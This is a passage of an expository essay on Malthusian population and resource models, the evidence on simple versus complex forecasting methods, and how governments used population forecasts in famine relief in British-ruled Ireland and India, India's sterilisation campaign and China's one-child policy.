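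Measuring the variables inside the mechanism allows an earlier test. In the mining example, total output per unit of capital changes slowly at first, and the country is still growing when a fifth of its capital is in mining. Someone who measured only total capital would see little reason to worry, even though the mining share had risen from 5 to 20 percent.

Nordhaus collected evidence of this kind for the United States. Between 1973 and 1989, output per hour of work rose by 6 percent a year in copper mines, 4.3 percent in iron mines and 3.4 percent in coal mines, compared with 0.7 percent in business outside farming. In oil and gas it fell by 3.5 percent a year. Oil was therefore becoming harder to extract, as the loop implies, while metals and coal were becoming easier. These figures cover one country and measure labour, while World3's loop depends on capital. But they are better evidence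 of whether the mechanism was operating than a chart of world output is.

World3 combines all these materials into one resource, so it cannot represent oil becoming harder to get while copper becomes easier. This also limits new uses of the model. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, considered whether it could help to study the resources that data centres use, where much of the demand comes from AI. A planner would want to know about electricity, water and particular metals, but World3 would treat the ores and fuels among them as a single stock.

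In Seneca Effect's *50+ years of World Models*, a defender of World3 concedes that the modellers built collapse into it, but adds that the United Nations' population projections leave out everything that could cause a collapse. Both points are fair, so neither result is independent evidence of whether a collapse will happen, because each follows from what the modellers included.

### Earth4All

In 2022 the Club of Rome and several research institutes launched Earth4All, a project with a new computer model and two main scenarios. In "Too Little Too Late", governments keep making decisions much as they do now. In "Giant Leap", they act quickly on poverty, inequality, women's education and rights, farming and clean energy. Reason's *The Club of Rome's New Malthusianism-Lite Report* gives these figures from one of the project's reports.

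| | Too Little Too Late | Giant Leap |
|---|---|---|
| Highest population, in the 2050s | 8.8 billion | 8.5 billion |
| Population in 2100 | about 7 billion | about 6 billion |
| Average yearly income per person by 2100 | $42,000 | $51,000 |
| Warming above the nineteenth-century level | 2.5°C | 2°C |

Neither scenario has a global food shortage. Population falls because people choose smaller families, and the report says humanity's main problem is distribution rather than population. The Club of Rome now warns more about climate change, damage to ecosystems and inequality than about running out of food or metals.

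Ronald Bailey, writing in Reason, objects that the incomes are too low, because economic growth of 2 percent a year would give about $66,000 per person by 2100. His figure is also an extrapolation, and it assumes that environmental damage will not slow growth, which Earth4All disputes. The rounded figures in the table also imply a total output of roughly $306 trillion in Giant Leap and $294 trillion in the other scenario, so most of Giant Leap's higher income per person comes from its smaller population.

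### What the extra variables bought and what they cost

World3 let its makers ask questions that a two-variable model can't answer. They could double the world's resources in the model and find that pollution stopped growth instead, or hold population steady and find that industry still exhausted the mines. A minister warned about one shortage might well ask what the next limit would be. Because the equations are public, critics could also find the assumption they disagreed with and change it. Brian Hayes, who wrote the American Scientist article, translated the whole program into another computer language to see how it worked.

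Hayes found more than 400 constants and other numbers in World3, and many decisions that no data could settle. For example, life expectancy in the model depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding, and the modellers had to choose how to combine them. If they added the effects, a world without health services would lose only that one benefit, but if they multiplied them, life expectancy would fall to zero. They chose to multiply and limited the result to between 20 and 80 years. Either choice is defensible, but readers can't tell from the charts that the modellers made one.

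Small models can also be unpredictable. Nordhaus built a Malthusian model with three equations and found that, depending on two numbers, output grew steadily, rose and fell in a regular cycle, or fluctuated with no pattern. In a model with 150 equations, it is much harder to find out which numbers have effects like these.

Climate models are far larger than World3, so size alone isn't the problem. Hayes points out that hundreds of scientists have spent decades testing them against careful measurements, and that they rest mostly on well-understood physics. About a dozen people built World3 in a year or two, and no comparable laws describe how families and investors behave. Allen (1975) concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that Forrester and Meadows overstated how suitable their model was for making policy.

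Forrester used such models for that purpose anyway. Hayes reports that in the 1970s Forrester recommended to a committee of the US Congress that governments cut investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. This would have left less food for people already alive. It might not even have slowed population growth, since *The Limits to Growth* itself observed that birth rates had fallen wherever economies had developed and stayed high where they had not.

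## What forecasting research finds about simple and complex methods

World3 contained hundreds of numbers that its makers had to estimate or guess. Forecasting researchers have studied whether complicated methods usually produce better forecasts, mostly with data on sales, the economy and population. They forecast the same thing with a simple method and a complicated one, and measure which came closer to what happened.

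### The case for simple methods

Green and Armstrong (2015) make the broadest claim for simplicity in *Simple versus complex forecasting*. They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it. Users should be able to explain the method, how the model represents existing knowledge, how its parts fit together, and how a forecast would help them decide. The number of variables doesn't matter under this definition.

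Green and Armstrong found 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. The simple method was more accurate, or about as accurate, in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods had 27 percent more error on average.

| Type of method | Comparisons | Simple method as good or better | Extra error of complex methods (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | 4 | 4 | 28.2 |
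| Extrapolation | 62 | 51 | 27.5 |
| Models of causes | 23 | 19 | 25.3 |
| Combined forecasts | 8 | 7 | 23.9 |

In one comparison of airline traffic forecasts one to three years ahead, exponential smoothing had about 11 percent less error than the average of ten econometric models that used more information. Exponential smoothing is a simple method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight.

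These results don't support leaving causes out of a model. Green and Armstrong also describe a forecast of US presidential elections that combined all 27 causes from nine published models with equal weights. Its error was 48 percent lower than the typical published model's. They count it as simple because anyone can follow it. A Malthusian model is simple in their sense too, but so is a model that also includes harvest yields and birth rates, as long as a minister can understand how it works.

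A model that people understand is also easier to criticise. Armstrong interviewed analysts at a firm that had paid a great deal for a model of how advertising affected its market share, and none of them could explain how it worked. Obscurity can also make research more persuasive. In an experiment that Green and Armstrong cite, 200 people with postgraduate degrees rated a research summary more highly when it included an irrelevant sentence containing an equation.

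### What the forecasting competitions add

Green and Armstrong chose the papers themselves, decided which method in each was simple, and call their estimate crude. Armstrong had already favoured simple methods in a 1984 review. They repeatedly asked for contrary evidence, but left out studies that defined complexity by the number of variables in a model. They also counted ties in favour of simplicity, and the researchers who wrote one paper on neural networks disputed Green and Armstrong's interpretation of it.

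A bigger limitation for the dispute about Malthus is that most of the forecasts were short-term. Many of the best-known comparisons come from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since the early 1980s. In the first, researchers forecast 1,001 series of figures 1 to 18 months ahead. The two simplest suitable methods had 34 percent less error than the more complex ones. The advantage was 27 percent in the second competition and only about 1 percent in the third. Green and Armstrong think contestants had by then learned not to enter the complex methods that failed badly.

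The fourth competition, M4, compared 61 methods on 100,000 series, according to *The M4 Competition* (2020). The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that none of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat a simple average of standard statistical methods, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change. The winning entry, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a statistical method with machine learning and was nearly 10 percent more accurate than the simple average.

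A machine-learning entry won the fifth competition, M5, in 2020. Contestants forecast Walmart's daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores over 28 days (*M5 accuracy competition*, 2021). The winner, an undergraduate in South Korea, averaged six machine-learning models for each series. This method's error was 22.4 percent smaller than that of the best simple benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to every product in every store and added up the results.

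The headline M5 result weakens Green and Armstrong's conclusion less than it appears to, because it concerns the best complex method and they averaged over all of them. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark, and most were more than 13 percent worse, so a company would have forecast more accurately with the benchmark than with a typical team. Kolassa (2021) adds in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* that the winner's forecasts beat the benchmark on only 58.5 percent of the individual series. Kolassa suspects that Walmart's sales suit simple methods because the company runs few special promotions.

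Kolassa, who works on retail forecasting at the software company SAP, also doubts that the extra accuracy always matters to a shop. Suppose a shop sells three units of a product in a week. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but if the product comes in packs of eight and the shelf is empty, the manager orders one pack either way.

### Why a simpler model can win

Imagine that forecasters could repeat the same exercise many times, each time with a different sample of past data. Their average squared error would be

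expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the average forecast is from the truth, usually because the model leaves out something important. Variance is how much the forecasts differ from one sample to the next, and it tends to increase with the number of quantities forecasters have to estimate. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict.

Suppose a town will have 100,000 people in ten years, give or take about 3,000 for events that nobody can foresee. A simple model leaves out a cause of growth, so its forecasts average 96,000, but they typically fall within 2,000 of that average. A complex model includes the missing cause and is right on average, but because it has more numbers to estimate, its forecasts typically miss by 6,000. In thousands, the squared errors are:

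| | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 16 | 4 | 9 | 29 |
| Complex model | 0 | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Simple model, four times the data | 16 | 1 | 9 | 26 |
| Complex model, four times the data | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The simple model forecasts better at first, even though it is known to be wrong. Extra data reduces variance but not the simple model's bias, so the two models perform equally well with twice the original data, and the complex model is better with more than that.

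This helps to explain the results of the M competitions. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that machine-learning methods did poorly in M4 when they were trained on each series separately. The two best entries learned from many series at once, which gave them far more data for each estimate. Someone forecasting the world's population has only one global series to learn from, although records from different countries can help with birth rates.

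A longer horizon can also remove the simple model's advantage, but only if its bias grows faster than the complex model's typical error. Suppose the simple model has a bias of 4 and a typical error of 2, and the complex model has a typical error of 6. If all three triple over thirty years, every squared term is nine times as large and the simple model is still more accurate. But the effect of an omitted cause may build up over time. If the bias grows ninefold instead, to 36, its square is 1,296, which exceeds the complex model's variance of 324. Leaving out falling birth rates had this kind of effect on the 1960 formula for world population.

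This example also gives the complex model the future value of the cause it includes. In practice, forecasters have to predict that value too. If a model relates migration to jobs, errors in the jobs forecast carry over into its migration forecast.

### Straight lines against births and deaths

Demographers mostly use the cohort-component method, which the American demographer Pascal Whelpton developed in the 1930s. IUSSP's *Cohort-component population projections*, a training page from the international association of population scientists, starts from an accounting rule:

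later population = population now + births − deaths + immigrants − emigrants

Forecasters divide a population by age and sex. They apply a death rate to each group, move the survivors up in age, and multiply the number of women at each age by a birth rate to estimate births. They add the people who move in and subtract those who move out.

*Evaluating the forecast accuracy and bias of alternative population projections for states* (Smith and Sincich, 1992) tested this method against much simpler ones. It compared forecasts for the American states, starting from five dates between 1955 and 1983, with later population counts. The table gives the average error, ignoring its direction, for four of the eight methods.

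| Method | After 5 years (percent) | After 10 years (percent) | After 20 years (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, adding the same number of people each year | 3.5 | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| Exponential, adding the same percentage each year | 3.9 | 7.0 | 16.2 |
| Census Bureau's cohort-component method | 3.7 | 6.1 | 12.4 |
| Government model relating migration to jobs | 4.0 | 6.5 | 12.8 |

Straight-line extrapolation did as well as the Census Bureau's demographers. Exponential extrapolation, which Malthus used for unchecked population, did worst over twenty years, with forecasts averaging 7.8 percent too high. But nearly all the differences between methods were small enough to be due to chance, and they depended on the starting date. Among twenty-year forecasts, the exponential ones had the largest errors of any method when made from 1965 and the smallest when made from 1970.

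Smith and Sincich think the detail didn't help because birth, death and migration rates are as hard to predict as the total, and forecasters extrapolate them from much the same history. This applies especially to American states, because people can move freely between them. The world as a whole has no migration, so the cohort-component method should do better there.

Smith (1997), in *Further thoughts on simplicity and complexity in population projection models*, reviewed the studies comparing the cohort-component method with other ways of forecasting total population. Six found that more complex models were no more accurate than simple ones, and one found that they were more accurate. Two of these studies looked at United Nations forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s, with mixed results. Michael Stoto found that a constant growth rate did at least as well as the UN for 24 world regions over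 five and ten years. Nathan Keyfitz found that the UN did better for individual countries, but Smith notes that most of its advantage disappeared when Keyfitz gave the constant rate a better starting value.

In 1995, the demographer Andrei Rogers introduced a collection of articles by asking whether simple models outperform complex ones. Smith, responding to the collection, thought it more useful to ask whether simple models are any less accurate, since a method that takes less work and is just as accurate is a reasonable choice. But a straight-line projection of total population can't be used to estimate how many schools or pensions a country will need, because it doesn't break the population down by age.

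Later research on birth rates found much the same. *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility* compared methods for predicting how many children women will have by the end of their childbearing years, using records from 29 countries. The crudest method assumes that today's birth rates at each age will stay the same. Only four of the 19 other methods consistently beat it, and two of those four were simple extrapolations. One of the researchers, Christina Bohk-Ewald, told the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2018) that some of the best methods were up to 40 percent more accurate than assuming no change. So forecasters can improve on the crudest method, but the most elaborate statistical methods did not consistently beat the better simple ones.

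### The United Nations' forecasts of a levelling-off

The UN's long-range forecasts of total population have been accurate. In 1958 it forecast a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, which was roughly 3 percent too high. Luck seems to have helped, because birth rates and death rates both fell further than the UN expected and these errors partly cancelled out.

The UN's forecasts of birth rates have a persistent error. According to *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?* (Eberstadt and Norrick, 2026), demographers assumed for decades that births would settle at a little over two per woman, the replacement level at which each generation is as large as the last. The UN built this assumption into its forecasts, even for countries already below two. In 2002 it lowered the long-run level for most countries to 1.85. Its newer methods allow a wider range but still project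 a partial recovery from very low birth rates, while rates in many countries have kept falling. The UN's main forecast for 2100 fell from 11.2 billion people in its 2017 edition to 10.2 billion in its 2024 edition.

In July, the Austrian newspaper Kurier reported in *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) that the UN still expected world population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s. In August, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Patrick Norrick forecast a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reports that they found birth rates trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting levelling-off in any.

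Forecasters who see no sign in 2026 that birth rates will level off may be right, but their evidence can't show when the decline will stop. In 1968 Ehrlich saw "no sign" of falling birth rates in poor countries, and within a few years they were falling in many of them. Today's forecasters could make the same mistake in the other direction. The UN wrongly assumed that birth rates would level off at replacement level because it seemed a natural place to stop, although no levelling-off had begun.

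The two forecasts differ sharply on birth rates but much less on population thirty years from now. The UN expects nearly 10 billion people in 2056, within about a tenth of the other forecast. The totals will differ much more in the second half of the century, as smaller generations have children of their own.

### Why resources are harder to forecast than population

Ehrlich's population forecasts held up much better than his famine forecasts, partly because population changes so slowly that even a large error about how many children people will have makes little difference at first. The world now has about 8.3 billion people and roughly 130 million births a year. If births continued at that rate for twenty years, adding 2.6 billion people, while 1.4 billion people died, the population would reach 9.5 billion. A forecaster who had expected 10 percent too many births would have overestimated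 that population by 260 million, or less than 3 percent.

Supplies of food and metals can change much faster, as India's wheat harvest did in the late 1960s, so they are harder to predict.

Oil forecasts have the same problem, even though oil really is finite. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes how the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, but drilling in shale rock took it past that record in 2018. Other forecasters have kept predicting that world production would soon peak, and it has kept rising. They had plenty of data and were right that oil is limited, but they could not tell from this how much companies could extract at a price people would pay.

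### Why an S-curve's ceiling is hard to find

Many of the oil forecasts came from fitting a sigmoid to cumulative extraction. Sandberg and colleagues explain that such fits often fail because early data are enough to estimate the growth well but contain almost no information about what later slows it.

Even perfect data on past growth would not always be enough to estimate a population's ceiling. Suppose a population grows at full speed until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow down. Two such populations, with ceilings of 10 billion and 50 billion, could have identical histories until they reached 5 billion. Verhulst's logistic curve avoids this problem in theory by assuming that the growth rate falls steadily from the start. If that assumption is wrong, fitting the curve only makes the forecaster too confident.

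Sandberg and colleagues also tested the case where the assumption is right. They took points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added random errors, and estimated the ceiling from five points. Over 500 trials, the estimates averaged 0.88. When they supplied the true early growth rate, the average was 1.04. The second result looks better than it should because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, a range centered on the true value. Single trials were also much less reliable than the average.

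Early estimates of a ceiling also tend to be too low. A logistic curve starts to slow at half its ceiling, and fits to incomplete data tend to put that point close to the present, so the estimated ceiling is often about twice the current level. Pearl and Reed's limit of about 200 million Americans was a little over twice the 92 million counted in the 1910 census. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate as a minimum, at least when the brake on growth strengthens at a constant or increasing rate as the quantity grows. A July 2020 forecast of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide was similarly low. By September 2021, recorded cases were already more than ten times as high.

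S-curves are much more reliable once growth has started to slow. One study in Smith's review found that logistic curves had forecast Britain's population between 1931 and 1971 at least as well as the detailed methods, probably because British growth had slowed long before. Knowing the ceiling independently also helps. This is possible for an epidemic, which can't infect more people than there are, but there is no such known limit for AI progress.

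The yearly increase in world population was largest around 1990, so the population curve has probably passed its inflection point. Forecasts of the peak still range from 9.0 billion to the roughly 12 billion that Bradshaw and colleagues got from their trend line. The data now rule out the 1960 formula, but they are consistent with peaks three billion people apart.

### Forecasts more than twenty years ahead

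Smith found little evidence about forecasts more than twenty years ahead, and doubted the value of population projections that long anyway, especially for small areas. In Smith and Sincich's data, the average error rose roughly in proportion to the forecast horizon.

The remaining evidence is individual forecasts, which people tend to remember because they were strikingly right or wrong. The UN's 1958 forecast was about 3 percent too high after 42 years. The 1960 formula was only about 10 percent too high after 39 years, but 21 years later it gave more than three times the actual figure, so accuracy at forty years is little guide to accuracy at sixty.

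Forecasters also tend to underestimate how wrong they could be. In the comparison of fertility forecasts, all but two methods gave ranges that were far too narrow. The University of Nicosia reports that the two best entries in the M4 competition were the first methods the organisers knew of that got such ranges right, and those entries had 100,000 series to learn from. A planner who relies on a single forecast of world population for 2080 has no comparable data, and should assume that the real range is wider than the published one.

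## What governments did with population forecasts

A government that takes a population forecast too literally may build too many schools. Some governments have done far worse, cutting famine relief or forcing people to be sterilised, and critics blame Malthusian models for the suffering. This criticism is fair only to the extent that the models changed what governments decided. Officials often had other reasons for the same decisions, and in China they were already forcing couples to limit births before they saw the famous projection.

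### Famine relief in Ireland and British India

From 1805 Malthus taught at Haileybury, the college where the East India Company trained its administrators. Charles Trevelyan, who studied there, later oversaw famine relief in Ireland from the Treasury in London. Blight ruined the potato crop repeatedly from 1845, and about a million people died. Government soup kitchens fed some three million people a day in the summer of 1847, but ministers closed them that autumn and left the cost of relief to Irish ratepayers. Many officials thought Ireland had too many people. But Trevelyan also regarded the famine as an act of Providence, and ministers believed that the state should not interfere with the grain trade, so it is hard to tell how much Malthus's theory influenced relief policy.

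*Malthusian Population Theory and Indian Famine Policy in the Nineteenth Century* (Ambirajan, 1976) compares two successive viceroys of India, Lord Northbrook and Lord Lytton, who both trusted the market to distribute grain but disagreed about Malthus. Northbrook thought India had plenty of unused land that farmers would cultivate once prices rose and transport improved, and he spent heavily to save lives. Lytton, who took over in 1876, believed that Indians already multiplied faster than their food supply. His government told the official in charge of relief in the south and west not to be too generous, and warned that debt and taxes could become deadlier than the famine. Sir James Caird, a member of the commission that investigated the famine, estimated that it caused five million extra deaths. The comparison is imperfect because the drought under Lytton lasted longer and covered much more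 of the country.

In a confidential memorandum of 1881, Sir George Couper, who had governed a famine-stricken province, argued that if the state kept labourers alive through a famine, they would multiply, and there would be more people to feed at the next poor harvest. Labourers were about 80 percent of the people who died in 1879. His argument is correct in the two-variable model, since the survivors of a famine lower income per person when land is fixed. But the model doesn't imply that their lives are worth less than the extra grain. Couper added that judgment, calling them "so low in intellect, morality, and possessions" that the state should not protect them from every natural check.

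Lytton also dropped the theory when it became inconvenient. Caird accepted that population was straining the food supply and concluded that the government should invest in farming. Lytton replied that food production had outpaced population even in the most crowded districts, so there was no immediate cause for alarm. Ambirajan calls the government's famine policy "a composite of many things", including free-market economics, helplessness and a certain callousness. Sweeney, in *Indian Railways and Famine 1875-1914*, writes that policy-makers blamed famines on poor distribution rather than low production, which is why they put so much faith in railways.

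### Deciding which countries to feed

In 1967 the American brothers William and Paul Paddock published *Famine 1975!*. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review*, they were an agronomist and a retired State Department official who accepted that farmers could grow much more food and that birth rates could fall, but didn't think either would happen in time. They proposed that the United States sort hungry countries by triage, as army doctors sort the wounded. The PorPor Books Blog says they considered India, Egypt and Haiti beyond saving and would have given them nothing, and thought Libya and the Gambia could survive without help. Pakistan and Tunisia would get food, partly because they had made some effort to control their populations.

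Ehrlich endorsed the scheme in *The Population Bomb*. As Demsas points out, he also wanted the United States to press India to sterilise men who had fathered several children, and to help by sending helicopters and surgical instruments.

No American government adopted the Paddocks' list. President Lyndon Johnson came closest during the droughts of the mid-1960s, when he used food aid to press India for family planning and changes in farm policy. American grain kept arriving, so Capital Research Center, a conservative group hostile to population programmes, overstates the case when it claims that Johnson refused to send food until India agreed to reward sterilisation.

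India's later harvests show that following the Paddocks' list would have been a serious mistake. According to *Malthus and the Theory of 'Unequal Powers'*, Indian grain output grew by more than 2.5 percent a year from the mid-1960s to 1980, slightly faster than the population, and the real price of grain has fallen since 1968. An army doctor examines the wounded before sorting them, but the Paddocks sorted countries by a forecast of harvests eight years ahead. If donors had cut off aid to India during the drought, many people would have died, and the deaths would have seemed to confirm that India was beyond saving.

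Critics at the time attacked the assumption that a crowded country must go hungry. The historian Geoffrey Barraclough pointed out that France had about as much farmland per person as India and exported food, and he called the proposal to abandon some nations "unsavoury rubbish" (The Press, *'Leave poorest to starve' argued*, 1975). In *Fear of Trying* (1975), a World Bank draft written as a reply to triage, Berg agreed that there had been warnings about the balance between food and population for at least a decade. He shared the Paddocks' worry but did not accept their remedy.

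### India's sterilisation campaign

India started the world's first national family planning programme in 1952, according to Hindustan Times. Indian History Collective traces the aim of limiting the size of Indian families to an international movement, and reports that officials were using coercion even before the state of emergency began in June 1975. Scott, in *Gender and Power*, describes how Prime Minister Indira Gandhi imposed the emergency after a court found her guilty of electoral misconduct and opposition to her grew. The emergency increased the government's power, and the authorities jailed opponents without trial.

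Indira Gandhi's son Sanjay, who held no government office, made mass sterilisation the centrepiece of a five-point programme, according to Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*. The historian Matthew Connelly, quoted in Econlib (2008), writes that people who refused could lose irrigation water, electricity, ration cards, rickshaw licences, medical care and pay rises, among other things. Officials from senior civil servants to train conductors had quotas to fill. The government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977, and an official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations.

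Even as a way to slow population growth, the campaign achieved little. India was adding about 13 million people a year. If each of the eight million operations prevented one birth, spread over the next ten years, the campaign reduced the yearly increase by about 6 percent. Many of the men already had all the children they wanted, which would make the effect smaller. EBSCO's *India Adopts Compulsory Birth Control* reports a strong backlash. Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, and the number of sterilisations fell below a million the following year, so the campaign also damaged the voluntary programme.

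Foreign lenders had helped to pay for family planning in India. Capital Research Center reports that the World Bank lent $66 million for sterilisation during the 1970s, and says the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations were among the organisations that pressed India to act. Madhyamam's *The Muslim village that bore West-funded forced sterilisation during Emergency* (2025) also says that the Bank funded the sterilisation drives and that the West appeared to endorse them. Neither account shows that foreigners chose the quotas or asked for force, but foreign organisations had pressed India for years to lower its birth rate, and their support continued during the campaign.

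Indian officials had worried about population for more than twenty years without sterilising people on this scale, so population forecasts can't explain why the campaign began when it did. The forecasts do help explain why a government that could suddenly do almost anything used so much of its power on vasectomies. Sanjay Gandhi's programme also included literacy and tree planting, but officials could count operations every day and demand more of them.

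### China's one-child policy

China's death rate fell by nearly 60 percent between 1950 and 1970, while women went on having nearly six children each. By the late 1960s the population was growing fast enough to double in 25 years (Brookings 2016). *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai 2015) describes how the government responded in the 1970s, well before the one-child policy, with a campaign that required late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. Births per woman fell from 5.81 in 1970 to 2.72 in 1978 (Gu and Cai 2011).

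The famous projection that China would have 4.3 billion people by 2080 came from Song Jian, a missile scientist trained in the Soviet Union. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a specialist in cybernetics, the control of machine systems, and a protégé of Mao Zedong's science adviser. Wang, Cai and colleagues note in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (2018) that his projection assumed three births per woman for a hundred years. Replacement level is about 2.1 births per woman, so with three births each generation is about 43 percent larger than the last. After four generations of 25 years, one billion people become a little over four billion.

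The number was a frightening argument against having three children, but Chinese women were already having fewer than that. With two births per woman, each generation would be about 5 percent smaller than the last, although the population would keep growing for some decades because so many people were young. The case for one child depended on a claim by Song's group that the best population for China in about 2080 was 700 million or less, roughly 300 million below the 1980 population. They also claimed that only a birth rate close to one per woman could achieve this. Like the 2.5 billion of Bradshaw and colleagues, that target combined guesses about resources with a judgement about how people ought to live.

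Song's method came from engineering. In an optimal control problem, an engineer describes a system by numbers that change over time, picks an input to adjust, and calculates the settings that will bring the system to a target as quickly as possible. Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy* describes an early 1970s paper, co-written by the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder, that applied this method to population, showing how to "steer" it from one age profile to another by choosing the birth rate. A Chinese delegation visited Olsder's university in 1975, and the mathematics may well have reached China that way. Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT* traces the whole policy to a campus bar there, which can't be right because China was already enforcing birth limits.

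Historians disagree about how much the projections mattered. *Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh, 2005) argues that Song redefined the problem and persuaded China's leaders that his solution "was the only way out", which broke a political deadlock. Whyte and colleagues put more weight on the leaders' own aims. Deng Xiaoping and others wanted income per person to rise as fast as possible, and they were considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song's projections gave them a scientific reason for it. The leaders would probably have tightened the limits anyway, and Song's work probably helped them choose one child over two.

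China had a milder option. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) describes Liang Zhongtang's proposal for a two-child limit with late marriage and wide spacing between births. A 1985 study showed that this could keep the country under its official target of 1.2 billion people in 2000. Under the stricter policy, China's population was more than 1.26 billion in the 2000 census.

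Sources also disagree about whether the idea came from *The Limits to Growth*. Greenhalgh says that Song reworked ideas from the Club of Rome. The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (2022) counters that he only extrapolated birth rates, which needs no world model, and that the Western work he cited was *Blueprint for Survival*, a British environmental manifesto. A reader commented on the post that the manifesto's lead author had seen an early copy of *The Limits to Growth* and was proposing policies in response to it. Song may therefore have picked up the Club's alarm without its method, as his projection covered only population and left out the food, industry and pollution that World3 included.

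In September 1980, China's Communist Party asked its members to have only one child, and this soon became compulsory for most couples. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. Resistance in the countryside led the government to let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. The government ended the one-child limit in 2015. Scientific American reports that the population is shrinking and that officials now encourage women to have children, against the wishes of many young people.

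### How many births did the limits prevent?

Chinese officials credited the one-child policy with preventing 400 million births. The figure originated in a study that the birth-planning authorities commissioned in the late 1990s, which drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970 and extended it. Whyte and colleagues found that officials later raised the total and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980. Other researchers have estimated the policy's effect by comparing China with other countries, and their results depend almost entirely on which countries they choose.

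| Limits covered | What would have happened without them | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| All since 1970 | The birth rate follows the straight line from 1950–1970 | 338 million fewer births by 1998 |
| All since 1970 | Births per woman fall as they did in Vietnam | 360 million fewer people by 2015 |
| All since 1970 | Births per woman fall as in 16 countries with similar birth rates in 1970 | 520 million fewer people by 2015 |
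| One-child policy only | Births per woman jump from 2.8 to 4.0 in 1980, then fall | 400 million fewer people by 2015 |
| One-child policy only | Births per woman follow a weighted average of other countries, mostly South Korea | No significant effect |

Goodkind made the three middle estimates. The comparison with Vietnam understates the combined effect of China's limits, because Vietnam had its own two-child policy from the late 1980s. The last estimate comes from *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019). They built an artificial China from countries that had resembled it in birth rates, income, schooling and other respects, then compared its later birth rates with China's actual ones. They estimated that the limits of the 1970s made a large difference to birth rates, but that the one-child policy made almost none.

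Goodkind's *Formal comment* on that study (2019) objects that South Korea, which makes up three quarters of the artificial China, was at least two decades ahead in economic development. Goodkind expects that births would have rebounded without the one-child policy, because women who had to postpone children in the 1970s would have caught up and the collective farms that had enforced the limits were breaking up. But the estimate assumes a jump to 4.0, and few countries have ever had one that large. Science's *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (2017) reports that critics called this jump the "secret ingredient" in the estimate.

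Without the one-child policy, births would probably have rebounded slightly, because couples began marrying younger after 1980 and births rose in 1981 and 1982 even under the policy. Goodkind also cites evidence that parents facing double the usual fines had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer births. The policy therefore probably prevented some births, but far fewer than 400 million. Neither a low nor a high estimate can show that it made the Chinese better off. If it prevented few births, the government inflicted the operations of 1983 to little effect, and if it prevented 400 million, it stopped far more families from having children they wanted.

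### How the birth rate became the thing to control

The forecasts turned into prescriptions when officials and scientists treated the one variable the model let them change as the only one worth changing. In the formula y = A × √(T / P), a government can raise income per person by 10 percent either by improving technology by 10 percent or by having 17 percent fewer people. If the modeller holds technology and land fixed, income per person can rise only if population falls. The conclusion that a country must cut its population therefore comes from that assumption, although it looks like a result.

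Ehrlich and Holdren's 1971 formula, I = P × A × T, gives environmental damage (I) as population times affluence times a factor for technology. The *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* says this suggests population must be controlled. But in the formula, halving any of the three factors halves the damage. Someone who wants to start with population needs a further argument that it is the easiest or least harmful factor to change.

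Optimal control makes the step harder to notice because it also requires a target, and the calculation includes only the costs the engineer specifies. This does little harm when guiding a missile, but Song's projections left out the costs of forced abortions and of parents having only one child to support them in old age. A one-child limit could look better than a two-child limit simply because it reached the target sooner.

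### What forecasts can and cannot be blamed for

Defenders of population forecasting reply that the use of force came from governments and their values, not from the models. Much of the evidence supports this. By the mid-1990s, 115 countries had large family planning programmes, according to IZA World of Labor's *How does the one child policy impact social and economic outcomes?*, and very few set compulsory quotas for couples. Governments have also used force to raise birth rates. In 1966 Romania's communist rulers, who thought the birth rate was too low, banned most abortions and made contraceptives hard to get. Thousands of women died after illegal abortions.

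Still, forecasts affected how much force officials thought they could justify. Couper and Song both presented harsh measures as the only way to avoid something worse, an argument that is persuasive only to people who believe the forecast.

The movement that spread these alarms also promoted voluntary contraception, and an experiment in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, measured its benefits. From 1977, local women trained as health workers visited married women in about half of some 150 villages. They came roughly every two weeks and offered a choice of contraceptives. The other villages had only the usual government services. Within about two years, a third of the women in the visited villages were using contraceptives, up from less than a tenth, and their birth rate was about a quarter lower than in the comparison villages.

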